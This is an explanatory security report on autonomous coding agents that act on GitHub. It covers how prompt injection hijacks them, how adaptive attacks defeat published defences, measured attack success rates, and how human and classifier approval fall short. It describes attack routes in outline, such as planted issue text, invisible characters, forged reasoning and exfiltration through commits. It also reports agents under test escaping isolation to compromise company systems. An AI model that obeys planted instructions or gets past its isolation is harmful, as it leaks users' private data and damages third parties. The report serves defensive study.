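# Securing autonomous software-developer agents that browse the web and act on GitHub

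## What the agent does and why its powers are dangerous together

An autonomous software-developer agent is a language model that does programming work by calling tools in a loop. The model reads its task and picks an action, such as opening a file or running a command. Ordinary software called the harness carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished. Claude Code, Codex, Devin and GitHub Copilot can all work this way.

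Early coding assistants only suggested the next few lines of code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, ranks coding tools by how much they may do without permission, from level 0 (autocomplete) to level 5 (an agent that sets its own tasks). Levels 3 and 4 matter most for security. At level 3 the assistant starts to run commands itself, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine. At level 4 nobody approves the individual steps. A person reviews only the finished result, and by then a flaw may already have reached shared systems. The same product can operate at level 2 for one user and at level 4 for another.

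### A bug fix from start to finish

A level 4 job might involve a company that publishes a small library for reading calendar files. The code is in a GitHub repository, which holds a project's files and a record of every past change. The repository is public, so anyone can read it. It belongs to the company's organisation, a shared GitHub account that groups repositories and controls who may do what in them. The organisation also has private repositories, which only approved people can open, and one of those contains the paid scheduling product that relies on the library.

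A stranger opens an issue, a public post on the repository's page, reporting that events running past midnight show up on the wrong day. A developer at the company asks the agent to fix the bug and make sure the paid product still works.

The agent reads the issue and its comments, then searches the web for documentation of the calendar format. It decides that the fix needs a newer time-zone package, which is code that an outsider wrote and published, and installs it. It edits the library and runs the tests for both the library and the private product. Then it saves its edits on a branch, a parallel line of the code that leaves the main version unchanged. It opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can review before someone merges it into the main version. Finally, it replies to the reporter that a fix is on the way.

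The agent needs a token to work on GitHub. A token is a credential that gives its holder specific permissions. The agent's token lets it read the organisation's private repositories and write to the public repository.

This work is risky because the agent handles untrusted content, even though the same work would seem routine for a human developer. Untrusted content is text, code or data that someone other than the agent's operator could have written. It includes the issue, the comments, the web pages, the package and the error messages that the package prints when a test fails.

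### Why the model cannot tell an instruction from a quotation

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. In the calendar example, the reporter could add a few lines to the bug description asking the agent to look something up in a private repository and include it in its reply. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, and in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) he complains that many people now confuse it with jailbreaking, where a user gets a model to say something its maker forbids. A company can dismiss a jailbreak as an embarrassment for the model's vendor, but a prompt injection harms the agent's own user.

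Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a database command, the visitor can type a piece of a command and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before inserting the visitor's text, so the database can never read that text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this does not work for prompt injection. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but natural language has no such grammar, and training teaches the model to follow instructions wherever they appear.

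The agent's harness joins the developer's request, the issue, the web pages and the test output into one sequence, and the model predicts how that sequence continues. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that the model does not distinguish "data" from "instruction" and only predicts the next piece of text.

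Harnesses label passages to distinguish the user's text from a tool's output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that these labels have too little effect inside the model. A command on a web page that sounds like a user ends up in the same region of the model's internal representation as a real user's command. The paper also tested forged reasoning inserted into prompts and tool outputs. Frontier models treated it as their own earlier reasoning, and the attack succeeded 60% of the time, against a baseline near zero.

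*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that turn all text, whoever wrote it, into vectors in one shared space, as current models do, unless something enforces a separation between instructions and data. The proof does not rule out making failures very rare or building a different kind of model. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) tests a different design, with separate streams for the system prompt, the user's input and the model's response, in two small models of 4 and 7 billion parameters. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, fell on nearly every benchmark without any training against attacks. It did not fall to zero, and results from small models on benchmark questions may not hold for an agent working in a large codebase.

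Software work makes the separation harder still. As Jha and colleagues point out, documentation legitimately contains instructions, such as the commands that install a project. A bug report is a request from a stranger that the developer has told the agent to act on. An agent that ignored every instruction from outsiders could not build the project, let alone fix it. The model therefore has to judge which of a stranger's instructions belong to the task.

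### The confused deputy

This matters mainly because the agent has the power to do harm. Security engineers call a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its own authority a "confused deputy". The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 memoir about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

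The user had no right to modify that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify whose authority it was using for each write. Hardy notes that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody granted the extra permission. Similarly, an agent can go from harmless to dangerous without any change to its model or prompt because an administrator has expanded its token's permissions.

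Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write there. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, so the compiler would not need to use its own authority. This remedy does not fit agents neatly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives some reasons: an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, and its authority passes along a chain of people, programs and services. The malicious request also arrives as a passage in a document, whereas the compiler received an explicit command. GitHub, at the end of the chain, receives a valid token and a well-formed request, with no indication that the idea came from a stranger's comment.

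David C concludes that language models are "inherently confusable", and that designers should limit what a confused one can do. He passes on a rule from a conversation between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. With a stranger's rights, an agent working on the calendar bug could still write the fix, because anyone on GitHub can read the public library, comment on the issue and propose a change from a copy of the code. But it could not test the fix against the private product, which was half of what the developer asked for.

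That rule follows from a more general principle, least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task requires. For the calendar bug, that would be read access to one private repository instead of all of them, permission to write to a branch but not to the main version, and no unrelated passwords on the machine. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, endorses the principle and explains why it is hard to apply to agents. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions in advance. An agent receives its job in loose everyday language, and the job changes as the agent learns more. Nobody knew at the outset that the calendar fix would require a time-zone package. How to reliably translate a request into an exact list of permissions, and revise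 that list as the work proceeds, is an open research problem.

Even if somebody solved this problem, the agent would still have the access its task needs, which in the example includes access to private code.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison gave the best-known account of which powers are dangerous together in June 2025. He used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that leaves an agent open to data theft, which is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it, requires all three. The agent must have access to the data, untrusted content must carry an attacker's instructions to it, and it must have a way to send the data out.

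His clearest case was GitHub's own MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. It could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, open private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had found there. The calendar agent has the same set of tools. Sometimes a single tool supplies two of the ingredients. In *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents*, Brennan (2025), writing for the company behind the coding agent OpenHands, notes that a plain command for fetching web addresses both exposes the agent to planted text and lets it send data out.

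The trifecta covers theft only. An injected agent that deletes a branch or inserts a weakness into the code has stolen nothing. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October of that year, widens the idea to take in such damage. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it holds, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
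- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all of these properties in one session, the agent should not run autonomously. It needs supervision, which Meta describes as human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The calendar fix introduces the properties one step at a time.

| Step | [A] Untrusted input | [B] Sensitive access | [C] Change or communication |
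|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | A stranger wrote it | | |
| Search for documentation | Anyone can publish a web page | | Search terms and page requests leave the machine |
| Install the package | Outsiders wrote its code and instructions | Its code runs beside any secrets on the machine | Its code may contact the network |
| Run the tests | Output can include text from the package | The tests load the private product's code | |
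| Open the pull request | | The token can write to the organisation's repository | The proposal is public |
| Answer the reporter | The reporter may write back | | The message is public |

No single row looks alarming, except perhaps the package. But under the rule, properties add up over the whole session, because what the agent read in the first step is still in the model's context at the last step.

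The example in Meta's rule that comes closest to this agent is a hypothetical "High-Velocity Internal Coder", which complies with the rule but does a different job. It writes and runs code across a company's internal systems, some of them in production, so it has [B] and [C]. It avoids [A] by filtering everything it reads according to who wrote it, and human reviewers release material that the filter has blocked by mistake. This is a sensible design for internal work, but with the calendar bug, the filter would block the issue in the first step. A colleague could retell the report in their own words, but the filter would still block the web documentation and the package.

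An agent may change configuration within a session. For instance, it may browse the web first, then permanently give up outside communication before it opens internal systems. This would work for the middle of the calendar task, where research comes before the private tests. It fails at the end because the pull request and the reply are themselves outside communication, and by then the model has read both a stranger's text and the company's private code.

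Meta's diagram of the rule originally marked every pair of properties as "safe". Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, liked the rule a great deal but objected that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered that [B] covers any sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can act only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a tight sandbox (an enforced boundary on the files, processes and network a program can reach). Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

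Hiding the private repositories from a coding agent does not remove [B], its sensitive access. If other people install the calendar library, the power to write to it is sensitive access, even if the code is public.

Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, or lesser results of an injection, such as a misleading answer. A design that satisfies the rule can still fail, for example because a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule is also a poor fit for agents that run in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or useless. It supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

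### What could go wrong

The harm people usually have in mind is that a hijacked coding agent will leak code and credentials. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) lists ordinary commits (saved changes to the code) as well as web requests among the ways it could do this. Anyone can read the commits in a public repository, so the agent can leak secrets through its normal output.

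A hijacked agent can damage the repository itself by writing insecure code or adding a malicious package. An attacker may not even need to plant an instruction. Jha and colleagues observe that a plausible but subtly insecure code example, left where the agent will find it, can be enough. The resulting flaw looks like an accidental bug.

If someone merges a bad change to the calendar library, the code runs on the company's build servers. It then runs on the machines of everyone who installs the next version, even though they never chose to use an agent.

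Agents can also harm third parties without an attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which agents being tested at OpenAI, with some model-level safeguards reduced, got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper therefore recommends limits that hold whether harmful behavior comes from a planted instruction, an error or a goal of the model's own.

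Brennan points out that programmers already take such risks by running strangers' installation scripts every day, mostly without trouble. As of August 2025, he reported, OpenHands had seen proofs of concept against its agent but no real attack. He expected the threat to grow as agents became more popular and more powerful. Less than a year later, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analysed eleven attacks on real products, including the coding tools Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

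### A guarantee and a failure rate

Brennan planted a dangerous command on a web page for OpenHands to read. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, detected the attack and refused to run the command. When the address looked more innocent, the agent tried to examine the script but still did not run it. Brennan calls this protection a soft block. It depends on the model's judgement, which varies with the wording.

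A hard block is a restriction outside the model that prevents a certain action, whatever the model outputs. For example, if the agent's machine has no network route to an attacker's server, the agent cannot send code there. This is a guarantee, because that specific harm stays impossible even when an attacker controls the model. A failure rate only measures how often a model or filter went wrong in some test.

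Failure rates can now be very low. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It ran 72 scenarios of planted instructions against recent Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, where an automatic check replaces a person's approval. None of the 720 attacks succeeded.

That result is impressive, but 720 failed attempts cannot confidently exclude a success rate of about 0.4% per attempt. If attempts are independent, a run of 720 failures would still occur about one time in twenty at that rate. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the success rate, so an attacker who tries 500 times at 0.4% has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. On a public site like GitHub, 500 attempts are easy to make. The true rate may well be far lower, but the calculation also favours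 the defence because it assumes that attackers choose at random from the test's scenarios, while real attackers look for whatever the test left out. Willison suggests they might use a malicious package whose installation looks like a normal part of running a project's tests. He still wants agents to run without access to data or tools that could do harm.

Low attack success rates are still useful, because a model that is hard to fool leaves fewer attacks for the other defences to stop. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts this but argues that security should not depend on the model being hard to fool.

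A guarantee holds only if its rule forbids the right things, the software enforcing the rule works, and every relevant action passes through that software. Claude Code once failed the first condition, even though its enforcement worked. It asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its makers had exempted a common network-testing command that turned out to be able to send secrets out. A guarantee also covers only the harm it is designed to prevent. For example, cutting off the network stops leaks over the network but does not prevent a bad patch. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubted that general-purpose agents built on current language models could offer meaningful guarantees.

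## How well models resist planted instructions

A developer can lower the attack success rate by training the model to ignore instructions embedded in data, or by scanning and cleaning outside text before the model reads it. Neither measure changes the agent's permissions, so an attack that succeeds can still do as much damage.

### Training, probes and filters

To train a model to resist planted instructions, the developer writes tasks in which a web page or a tool's output contains one, and runs the model on them. The developer then adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to finish the user's task and less likely to obey the planted text. After enough of this training, the model tends to ignore planted instructions it has never seen. But training doesn't make obeying them impossible, and it doesn't guarantee that the model will resist text unlike the training examples, which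 an attacker is free to write.

A fixed collection of attacks also loses its value once models have learned to resist it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play, where models improve by competing with one another. The attacker keeps producing new attacks, which OpenAI uses to find and fix weaknesses before a wide release, partly because its latest models had saturated the usual robustness tests. A model trained against GPT-Red learns to resist the attacks GPT-Red can find, which may not include every attack a person would think of.

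Anthropic uses "probe" to mean an automatic check on text that a tool returns. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), when Claude fetches a web page, a file or a tool's output, the probe checks it for attempts to hijack the model. If something looks like an attempt, the system adds a warning to the model's context before passing on the result. The model still has to decide what to do about the warning, so this is a soft block in Brennan's sense.

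Any such check needs a threshold. If it is low, the probe flags many innocent pages, because software documentation is full of instructions to run something. Raising it reduces these false alarms but lets politely worded attacks through. No threshold separates attacks from innocent pages perfectly, since the same sentence can be routine in one repository and malicious in another.

Filters for hidden characters are simpler. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some characters that are invisible on a screen. An attacker can use them to write text that a model reads but a person can't see. The filter deletes these characters before the model receives the text. Unlike training or a probe, it follows a fixed rule, so it can guarantee that the characters on its list never reach the model.

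The filter's guarantee covers very little, because the same instruction in ordinary letters passes through. Hiding text mainly helps an attacker fool human readers, and a level 4 agent may act on an issue before any person reads it. The filter also can't delete every invisible character, since Persian spelling and combined emoji rely on some of them.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

The best-known test of published defences is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It covers 12 defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the papers proposing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

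The title gives the reason for testing this way. A designer has to commit to a defence first, and the attacker can then study it. Security researchers therefore assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, a convention that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Many evaluations of language-model defences had instead used easier tests, either replaying a fixed list of attacks that had worked on earlier models or running a generic automated attack on a small computing budget. The attack success rate on an old list can be near zero because the designer trained the defence on similar attacks, so the rate is a poor guide to how well the defence will resist an attack written afterwards.

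Each defence was tested on roughly the same benchmark as in its own paper, so the rates below can't be compared across rows. The fixed attacks in the table come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools to carry out simulated tasks.

| Defences | How they work | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the untrusted text as data, or repeat the user's request after it | Above 95% for both, against as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
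| StruQ, Meta SecAlign | Train the model on examples of injection | Every case tested for StruQ; 96% for Meta SecAlign, against 2% for fixed attacks |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | A separate model flags suspicious text | Above 90% for the first three; 71% for PIGuard |
| Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly knows nothing about | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |
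| RPO, Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Add an optimised prompt, or train the model on attacks | 98% for RPO; 100% for Circuit Breakers |

The training results are the most relevant to current practice. Nasr and colleagues compare them with older work on image classifiers, where training against a fixed set of altered images did not protect against new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the current model throughout training did help, but only against the kinds of attack used. OpenAI's self-play training with GPT-Red takes the same approach, so the failure of StruQ and Meta SecAlign does not show that it must fail as badly.

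Many of the successful attacks did not look harmful or openly contradict the user, so detectors could flag them only by also flagging a lot more innocent text. Combining several detectors did not solve this. According to the paper, detectors are still worth having because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks.

These attackers had unusually good conditions. They had large computing budgets and, when attacking a detector, saw its confidence score after each try. A stranger who files a GitHub issue gets no such feedback from the company's agent, but can buy the same coding product and practise on a private copy. The paper also reports on an online competition with more than 500 human participants, who often had limited information about the system. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively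 succeeded every time.

The models in these experiments, including Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, so the 90% figures don't estimate how often an attack would work on a model from late 2026. The lasting finding about method is that a near-zero success rate for attacks not tailored to a defence doesn't rule out a rate near 100% for attacks that are.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to run the test Willison described, in which 720 attacks on Claude Code failed. The test compared Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, with OpenAI's Codex, and Anthropic published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. However, Trajectory Labs did not share its 72 scenarios with Anthropic. It ran each one ten times, using the latest public versions of both products on 17 July 2026. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would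 have caused irreversible harm to the user, such as stolen data, financial fraud or phished credentials.

Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 each resisted all 720 attempts in auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With the additional safeguards off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, or two in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts (42 of 720) succeeded in Codex's Auto-review mode, where an automatic reviewer replaces a human reviewer, and 19.03% (137 of 720) succeeded in Full Access mode, which has no reviewer.

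Claude without the safeguards therefore did better than GPT-5.6 Sol with its reviewer, which suggests that most of the difference came from the models. The test can't show how much auto mode adds for Claude, because so few attacks succeeded without the safeguards. If the safeguards had no effect and the true success rate was two in 2,160, all 2,160 attacks would still fail about 14% of the time. The benefit is much clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, since Auto-review cut the number of successful attacks by more than two thirds.

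Several conditions limit the comparison:

- The attacks came from tuning against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results.
- Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built. This left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions.
- GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at a high one.
- OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published, and the results do not cover it.

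Tuning the attacks on Opus 4.7 could have favoured either company. The attacks might work better on later Claude models than on a competitor's model, which would make Anthropic's result more impressive. Or Anthropic might have fixed the weaknesses in Opus 4.7 that the attacks relied on. Nobody adapted the attacks to the models under test or to auto mode, so by the standard of Nasr and colleagues this was a fixed test, though harder and more realistic than most of those they criticised.

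Leaving out the browser extension also affects how the numbers apply to a deployment. Anthropic describes them as measuring the underlying model, not everything a deployment might include. OpenAI's models had higher attack success rates on browser tasks than on tasks where tools returned plain text, so its own extension might have made a difference there. The browser results may be too pessimistic for the calendar agent, which mostly reads issues and documentation as text.

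### What the system cards report

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a system card. Anthropic's recent cards give injection rates for several kinds of work. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports the browser results for Claude Opus 4.8, and Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports the coding results for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the card for Claude Opus 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures from an August 2026 update.

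| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser, per attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
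| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark, after 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | Injection by the user | about 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Injection through tools | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% | TechRepublic |

Anthropic's models have improved quickly. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 still failed on nearly a third of browser attacks, and safeguards cut that rate by a factor of about 60. Of the results in the table, Fable 5's coding figure probably best reflects the work of a software-developer agent, and it comes from attacks that adapted to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 matched or improved on Fable 5 in coding, tool use, computer use and browsing, according to Anthropic's card for that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September,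 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so these results describe earlier models.

OpenAI's two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of about 75. The lower one is for users who try to override the model's higher-priority instructions. Text planted in web pages, repositories and tool results, which is the threat to the calendar agent, succeeds far more often. OpenAI has also broadened its testing. VentureBeat noted that the April system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and outside services. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September for its next model, warns that seeing no failures in an alignment test does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. The same applies to injection tests.

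Google had disclosed less when VentureBeat compared the companies in March 2026. It claimed in its Gemini 3 model card that the model resisted injection better, but gave no absolute attack success rates, so readers can't tell how resistant the model is. Halving the rate could mean a drop from 40% to 20%, which is still too high to trust the agent with an access token, or from 0.4% to 0.2%, which would be among the lowest on record.

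Even the absolute rates are hard to compare across companies. The Trajectory Labs result for GPT-5.6 Sol in Full Access mode is about five times OpenAI's figure for attacks through tools, because the tasks and attacks differed. A shared benchmark helps somewhat. The security company Gray Swan built one with British and US government AI-testing bodies and several model developers. It has since grown, and the version described in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. People wrote these attacks to use against leading models in public competitions, and Gray Swan selected the ones that also worked well on other models.

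Anthropic reports results on this benchmark only for models that were not targets in the competitions. According to the card, targets typically score worse because participants often tailored their attacks to them. Excluding them makes the comparison between models fairer, but the published rate probably understates what an attacker could achieve by tailoring attacks to one product.

According to the card, when one of Anthropic's blocking classifiers flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 may answer instead of Fable 5.1. A cybersecurity classifier causes this in some benchmark scenarios, and Anthropic's results include the effect. A developer who asks an agent to fix a security bug might therefore get the older model's resistance to injection for part of the job without choosing it.

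### From a rate to the chance of a breach

The percentage of attempts that succeed does not show how many scenarios an attacker can exploit. Trajectory Labs counted 42 successful attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review mode, with ten attempts per scenario. These could come from as few as five scenarios where the attack nearly always worked, which a company could find and fix. They could also come from as many as 42 scenarios where it worked once each, in which case more than half of the scenarios are open to anyone who keeps trying.

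The same uncertainty affects the result of zero, because the earlier limit of about 0.4% treats all 720 attempts as independent. The ten runs of each scenario use the same task and planted text, and differ only through randomness in the model's output. If all ten fail, the tenth failure may add almost nothing to the evidence from the first. If the 72 scenarios are the independent units, the limit at 95% confidence is the p that solves (1 − p)^72 = 0.05, which is about 4%.

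The truth probably lies between these limits. Statisticians handle repeated measurements like this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the number of attempts, m is the number of attempts per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same scenario. With N = 720 and m = 10, the attempts are equivalent to 720 independent trials if ρ is 0, about 131 if it is 0.5, and 72 if it is 1. At ρ = 0.5, the limit is about 2.3%. Nobody can estimate ρ from results with no successes, so the correct limit can't be determined from the Claude results alone.

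An attacker's chance of success grows with the number of attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the formula given earlier. At 0.09% per attempt, the rate for Claude without auto mode's safeguards, that chance is about 9% in 100 attempts, 59% in 1,000 and 99% in 5,000. The coding test for Fable 5 allowed 200 attempts per scenario, and at the measured rate of 0.41% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success.

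Real attacks are not independent, and the formula can err in either direction. Suppose one planted text never works on a certain model and another works half the time. An attacker who posts the first text a thousand times will never succeed, however high the average success rate of the two. Repetition also makes an attack easier to detect on GitHub, where issues are public. Maintainers may notice a flood of strange bug reports, GitHub may close the accounts, and the model's developer may collect the attempts and train the model to resist them.

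A competent attacker, though, changes the text after each failure, and can test each version on a private copy of the product where no maintainer is watching. The chance of success then rises from one attempt to the next, which the formula does not account for. This process raised the attack success rate against the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* from near zero to above 90%.

Once an attacker finds a text that works, reusing it takes almost no effort. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, which compromises every agent that summarises it. Agents running the same model share its weaknesses, so many can fail at once. A rate of 0.09% could mean that about one company in a thousand is breached each time somebody tries, or that nothing happens for months and then one issue template works on nearly every repository where the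 agent reads it.

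## Approval by people and by classifiers

Training and filters aim to stop planted instructions from fooling the model. Approval comes later, after the model has proposed an action. The harness carries out the action only if a person or a second model, called an approval classifier, approves it. Approval can therefore stop an attack that has already taken over the agent. It can also stop the agent's own mistakes, which a filter on incoming text would miss.

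### Asking a person first

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. It shows the developer the proposed action and waits for an answer. This is one form of the supervision that Meta's Rule of Two requires for a job like the calendar fix.

But an agent that waits for a person at every risky step is no longer a level 4 agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, 720 of which would have interrupted someone under manual approval. A developer who left an agent to fix the calendar bug overnight might find it still waiting in the morning for permission to install the time-zone package. Brennan calls confirmation a "stopgap" that turns engineers into babysitters without adding much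 security, because they say yes without looking.

Anthropic's figures support Brennan. In August 2026, the company reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe commands, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic attributes the gap to many people approving prompts by reflex. That is probably right, though a plan also gives a developer more to disagree with than a request to list files.

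Many developers turn off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either run Claude Code with its permission checks bypassed or told it to stop asking about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI let Codex run any command beginning with "python" without asking, which permits almost any program to run.

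Reading the prompt may not help much either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and traced 105 of them partly to how users reviewed actions. Of those, 80 involved a user who had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved an uninformative prompt. A prompt shows a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

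Security researchers call the loss of attention from repeated approval requests "approval fatigue". *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates it with two imaginary guards for the same agent. The first sends a person five actions to approve, and the person reads each request. The second sends hundreds and gives a worse result despite the added oversight, because by the three-hundredth request the person is approving everything, including the malicious action.

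Many developers who carefully review an agent's code are less careful with its approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67% did, too small a difference to rule out chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more without close review.

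Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The answers are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

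At level 4 a person still reviews the finished pull request, and attention may fade there too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months. The reviewers may have been right to relax, since the agents received updates during the study and nobody measured whether the code they wrote improved. Yu and colleagues think habit is a better explanation, because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less.

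### The study of 1,053 testers

To test approval fatigue directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

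The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two stopped the command, so we can calculate how often both did and how often neither did.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that got past the classifier therefore seem to have been harder for people to spot too, and a second check adds much less when it tends to miss the same things as the first.

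People's refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fifty prompts is not many, since Anthropic says developers may face dozens or hundreds a day. But even the early rate is very low, so fatigue only partly explains why people approved dangerous commands.

Some of the rest may come from the artificial task. The testers were not working on their own code, and a destructive command in someone else's test environment threatened nothing they cared about. But they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more alert than usual. The study shows how people behave when clicking through a series of prompts, but not how well an engineer would judge a single change to a live system with time to read it and a reason to worry.

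Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. This comparison avoids the artificial task, but a model graded the harm, and the sample included only accounts that had agreed to share data. Users also chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

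### How auto mode decides

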